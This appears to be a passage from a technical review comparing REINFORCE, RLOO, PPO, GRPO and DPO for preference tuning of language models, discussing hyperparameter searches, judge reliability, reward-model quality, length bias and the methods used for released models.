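With a baseline, REINFORCE is 7 to 12 points ahead of PPO. The difference between two of these win rates has a standard error of about 5 points, so no single column is decisive, but REINFORCE leads on both tasks and with both judges. Even without a baseline, REINFORCE is 5 to 8 points ahead of PPO here.

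The search was the same size for both methods, but less useful to PPO. For both, it covered the learning rate, the KL coefficient and the sampling temperature. It left out PPO's other settings, such as $\lambda$, the clipping range and the training of the value network. In the experiments on value networks, $\lambda$ alone made a large difference.

Spangher and colleagues also estimate that their judge is right only about 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, even a method whose answers were all better would have an expected win rate of only about 70%. GRPO's 75% win rate on 200 prompts could be due to chance, or the judge may have systematically favoured something GRPO learned to produce. Some of the models they trained collapsed into repeating a single word fragment, and they warn that a high reward can hide this.

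### Where PPO draws level or wins

The clearest counterexample on a preference task comes from Chai and colleagues' macro-action experiments. On Reddit summaries, RLOO only matched their ordinary PPO in learned reward, and PPO with macro-actions beat both by a wide margin.

The abstract of *REINFORCE++* makes the more modest claim that REINFORCE can perform comparably to PPO with less computation and train more stably than GRPO. But outside language, *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) found that PPO scored higher than REINFORCE, with or without a baseline, at fine-tuning an image generator.

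No one has yet compared RLOO on human preferences with a version of PPO that includes the value-network fixes that made PPO work for long reasoning. Those fixes might help less on short answers, where a value network has less noise to remove.

| Comparison | Settings tried for PPO | Settings tried for REINFORCE | Random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadian and colleagues | 2 | 3 | None reported |
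| Li and colleagues (ReMax) | 1 reported | 1 reported | 3 |
| Wang and colleagues | 75 | 8 | None reported |
| Spangher and colleagues | 27 | 27 | None reported |

The number of PPO settings tried doesn't predict the size of the gap. PPO was 3 points behind in the ReMax study, which reported no search, but 26 points behind on Arena-Hard after the largest search. This fits Wang and colleagues' remark that PPO is more sensitive to its settings, but the gap could also have come mainly from parts of PPO that nobody varied.

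### DPO and fresh completions

DPO's results depend on where its preference pairs come from. With a fixed set of pairs, DPO trailed ReMax by 13 points in Li and colleagues' experiment and REINFORCE by 17 on AlpacaEval 2 in NVIDIA's. In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, DPO trailed REINFORCE on summaries but beat the moving-average version on both dialogue tasks. Its dialogue answers with Llama averaged 104 tokens, the longest of any method, and the judge may have favored their length. When Spangher and colleagues collected new pairs throughout training, DPO matched REINFORCE with a baseline.

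The updates themselves are similar. With two completions per prompt, RLOO's gradient is

$$\frac{R(x, y_w) - R(x, y_l)}{2}\,\Big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big)$$

where $y_w$ is now the completion with the higher reward. DPO's update has the same bracket with a different weight in front. RLOO weights a pair by its reward gap, while DPO's weight shrinks as the policy learns to separate the pair. RLOO always draws its pairs from the current policy, so it corrects the mistakes the policy makes now. Fresh samples probably explain more of DPO's deficit than the form of its loss does.

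When Li and colleagues applied ReMax to a model already trained with DPO, the resulting model had a win rate of 84.7% over the supervised model, the highest in their comparison.

### Reward models, judges and long answers

All these methods optimise a learned reward, so its quality limits what any of them can achieve. *RewardBench 2* (2025) ran PPO from one starting model, Tulu 3 8B, with 17 different reward models. The best run outperformed the DPO version of Tulu 3. Results dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or when its training prompts differed from those used for PPO. The choice of reward model could therefore make an algorithm look good or bad. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* says that results usually vary less between algorithmic variants than between popular preference datasets.

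Reward models and judges can both favour long answers, which also complicates the comparison. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of RLOO on Llama-3-8B with the default settings of OpenRLHF, an open-source training library. It compares RLOO with a method that keeps the leave-one-out advantages but replaces clipping with a quadratic penalty on changes to the policy. The two had similar raw win rates on AlpacaEval, but RLOO was 3 to 4 points behind after adjustment for length, so part of its raw win rate came from longer answers. RLOO also lost 12–16% on tests of general ability such as ARC and HellaSwag, while the other method lost much less.

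NVIDIA's REINFORCE model also wrote answers 27% longer than before tuning, but its length-adjusted score was high. The preference data may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues instructed annotators to penalise unnecessary verbosity and to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers. A reward model trained on such choices rewards padding less. Wang and colleagues still caution that the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was probably weaker than some of the models in the comparison and might not recognise the better answer.

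Over-optimisation also appeared in the ReMax experiments. Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct against a public reward model, using prompts from user-shared conversations. The trained model's AlpacaEval win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 92.8% to 94.8% with 20,000 prompts, then fell to 92.8% with 40,000. The same decline occurred with two other sources of prompts, though each result comes from a single seed. A better gradient estimator does not prevent this, because it follows the learned reward more closely, including its errors.

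### Released models and current practice

NVIDIA released the REINFORCE-trained model from its comparison as Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct. Its Arena-Hard score of 85.0 was the highest on record at the start of October 2024. Google also used a variant of REINFORCE with a KL penalty to tune its first Gemma models on preferences, according to its 2024 report. Apple's 2024 report on its foundation models describes using leave-one-out advantages and replacing PPO's clipping with a KL-based limit on updates.

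RLOO remains available in open-source tools such as Hugging Face's TRL library, whose *RLOO Trainer* follows Ahmadian and colleagues' paper. The clipping-free experiments in 2026 used RLOO as their standard method for preference tuning. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (October 2026), a mathematical treatment, presents RLOO as the modern form of REINFORCE. Availability is weaker evidence of use than a developer's own account of a released model, and developers of the leading closed models rarely name the algorithm they use.

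Developers of open models do not agree on one method. Tulu 3 8B has a DPO version, and the *RewardBench 2* experiments used PPO on the same starting model. GLM-5.2's training uses a value network in a different stage, reinforcement learning for agents, so this isn't evidence of which algorithm its developers would choose for human preferences.
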